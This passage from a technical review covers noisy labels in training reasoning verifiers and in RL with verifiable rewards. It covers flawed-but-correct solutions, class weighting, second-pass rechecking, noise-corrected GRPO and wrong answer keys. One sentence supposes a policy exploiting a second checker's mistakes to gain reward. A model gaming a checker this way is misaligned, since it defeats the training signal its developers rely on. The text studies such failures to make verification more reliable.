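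The figure is lower on easier problems. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude flagged flawed reasoning in 26.3% of those with a correct answer. The team then ranked the correct-answer solutions with a step verifier and discarded the lower half. This removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, only moderately better than the 50% that random discarding would have removed. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

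Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, checked a 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K solutions with a program instead of a judge. The program recomputed the arithmetic, looked for contradictory values and impossible quantities, and rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers. It matches text patterns, so it may reject some sound solutions, and it passes any arithmetic it cannot parse. Even so, after five rounds of fine-tuning on its own solutions, the model reached 91.0% with the filter and 85.8% when Zhang kept every solution with a correct answer.

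As the policy improves, a larger share of flawed solutions are labeled "correct", which weakens the verifier's training. Suppose every wrong answer involves flawed reasoning, 26% of right answers do too, and the verifier spots every flaw. If 30% of 2,000 solutions have right answers, about 1,560 solutions are flawed, and only 10% of these are labeled "correct". If 95% have right answers, about 600 are flawed, and 83% of these are labeled "correct". A verifier trained on these labels with log loss should then give a solution with an obvious flaw a score of 0.83. Training on balanced classes would lower this score to 0.21, because flaws are still more common among wrong answers.

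### What false labels do to the corrections

Class weights magnify false labels along with true ones. In the example with 2,000 solutions, 233 are labelled "incorrect" and 1,767 are labelled "correct". LaSeR's formula gives each "incorrect" label a weight of 4.3 and each "correct" label a weight of 0.57. The 133 mislabelled solutions are 7% of the data but get 29% of the total weight.

Random mistakes by the checker do limited damage. A verifier that recognized every correct solution would learn to score correct solutions 0.64 instead of 1 and wrong ones 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 would still separate them. But real mistakes follow patterns. If the checker rejects every correct solution whose answer contains words, the verifier learns to reject those solutions too, and adjusting its scores cannot separate them from wrong ones.

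The same faulty labels bias the confusion matrix, and with it the estimated share of correct solutions. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

estimated wrong share = true wrong share / (1 − share of old "incorrect" labels that are false)

Suppose a developer measured TPR and TNR when 80% of solutions were correct, and 22% of the "incorrect" labels were false. Using those rates, the developer would estimate that a new policy with a 5% error rate is wrong 6.4% of the time. If the developer had measured them when 50% of solutions were correct, the estimate would be 5.3%. Labels from a weaker policy thus give a more accurate estimate here, although TPR and TNR measured on that policy are less likely to hold for the new one.

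A verifier trained on the checker's labels will probably share the checker's mistakes, so it will look better than it is when measured against those labels. Suppose the example verifier rejects 190 of the 1,900 correct solutions, including all 133 that the checker rejected. Measured against the checker, its TPR is 0.97 and its TNR is 0.91, so its J appears to be 0.88, when its true J is 0.70.

### Checking rejected solutions again

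Since rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, a developer can send only the rejected solutions to a second, more flexible checker. The second checker has fewer solutions to check as the policy improves. With f = 0.07, the first checker rejects 72% of solutions when 30% are correct, but only 12% when 95% are correct.

Huang and colleagues gave language models the answer key and had them recheck solutions that a rule-based checker had rejected. About 17% of these were in fact correct. The best model recovered 86% of the correct ones with a precision of 0.90, so it accepted about 2% of the wrong solutions. If it did equally well in the 2,000-solution example, 117 solutions would still be rejected, and 19 of those labels would be false, or 16% instead of 57%.

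Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do the second check and used it while training policies with GRPO. One 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 54.5% accuracy over four benchmarks when trained with the second check and 51.8% without it. Another policy of the same size averaged 60.0% with it and 57.2% without it. The second check added 6% to the computation. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues did not report how often the second checker accepts wrong answers.

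A policy is less likely to exploit the second checker's mistakes when the checker only labels stored solutions for training a verifier, because the policy that wrote those solutions was not rewarded for doing so.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Another approach leaves the false labels in place and adjusts the training signal. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapted a 2013 method by Natarajan and colleagues to reinforcement learning. They replace each reward with

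(reward − g) / (1 − f − g)

whose average is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Standard GRPO's normalization would cancel this change, so they also replace the standard deviation in it with an estimate of its value under a perfect checker.

In one experiment, the reward came from a checker model that accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. The correction requires that the two error rates are known and sum to less than 1, and that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether a solution is correct.

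Knowing the rates becomes harder as errors become rare. For a verifier's training loss with g = 0, the method leaves the loss on "incorrect" labels alone and changes the loss on each "correct" label to

(loss if correct − f × loss if incorrect) / (1 − f)

The subtracted terms add up to the loss from the false labels. In the example, the 1,767 "correct" labels cancel 133 of the 233 "incorrect" ones, which leaves the 100 true errors. A developer who wrongly set f to 0.10 would cancel 196 and leave 37. At f = 0.12, the estimated number of errors would be negative. At a correct share of 0.50, the same two values of f would leave 967 and 943 of the 1,000 true errors.

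El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates on a set with as many wrong answers as right ones, and made the wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones. Such errors may be easier to detect than a policy's own. If so, the estimate of g is too low.

The assumption about what causes the checker's mistakes fails when the key is wrong. On a problem with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct solution, and if the key matches one of the policy's usual mistakes, it accepts that mistake every time. Its J is then negative on that problem, even if J is positive on average, so one pair of rates cannot describe the checker on every problem.

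Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with a published set of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which other researchers had used as deliberately false answer keys. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a second model compared them with the published answers. At least 16.4% of the published answers were right, and Zhu and Kang removed them.

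They then trained the same model with half of the keys wrong, using GRPO and five variants. One variant applied a related noise correction using the true error rates. All five variants ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys, and none beat GRPO with the same wrong keys by more than 2 points on every benchmark. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that the same correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when false rejections depended on the answer's format. In that case, the developers estimated f during training by sending about 10% of rejected solutions to a small model.

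Repairing the keys worked better than the noise correction. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples by hand from BIRD, a set of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%), with a second person checking each correction. Five models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the original set. Models trained on the original set with the noise correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected set. These experiments trained policies directly on the checker's rewards, so they don't show how much the same repairs would raise a verifier's TNR.
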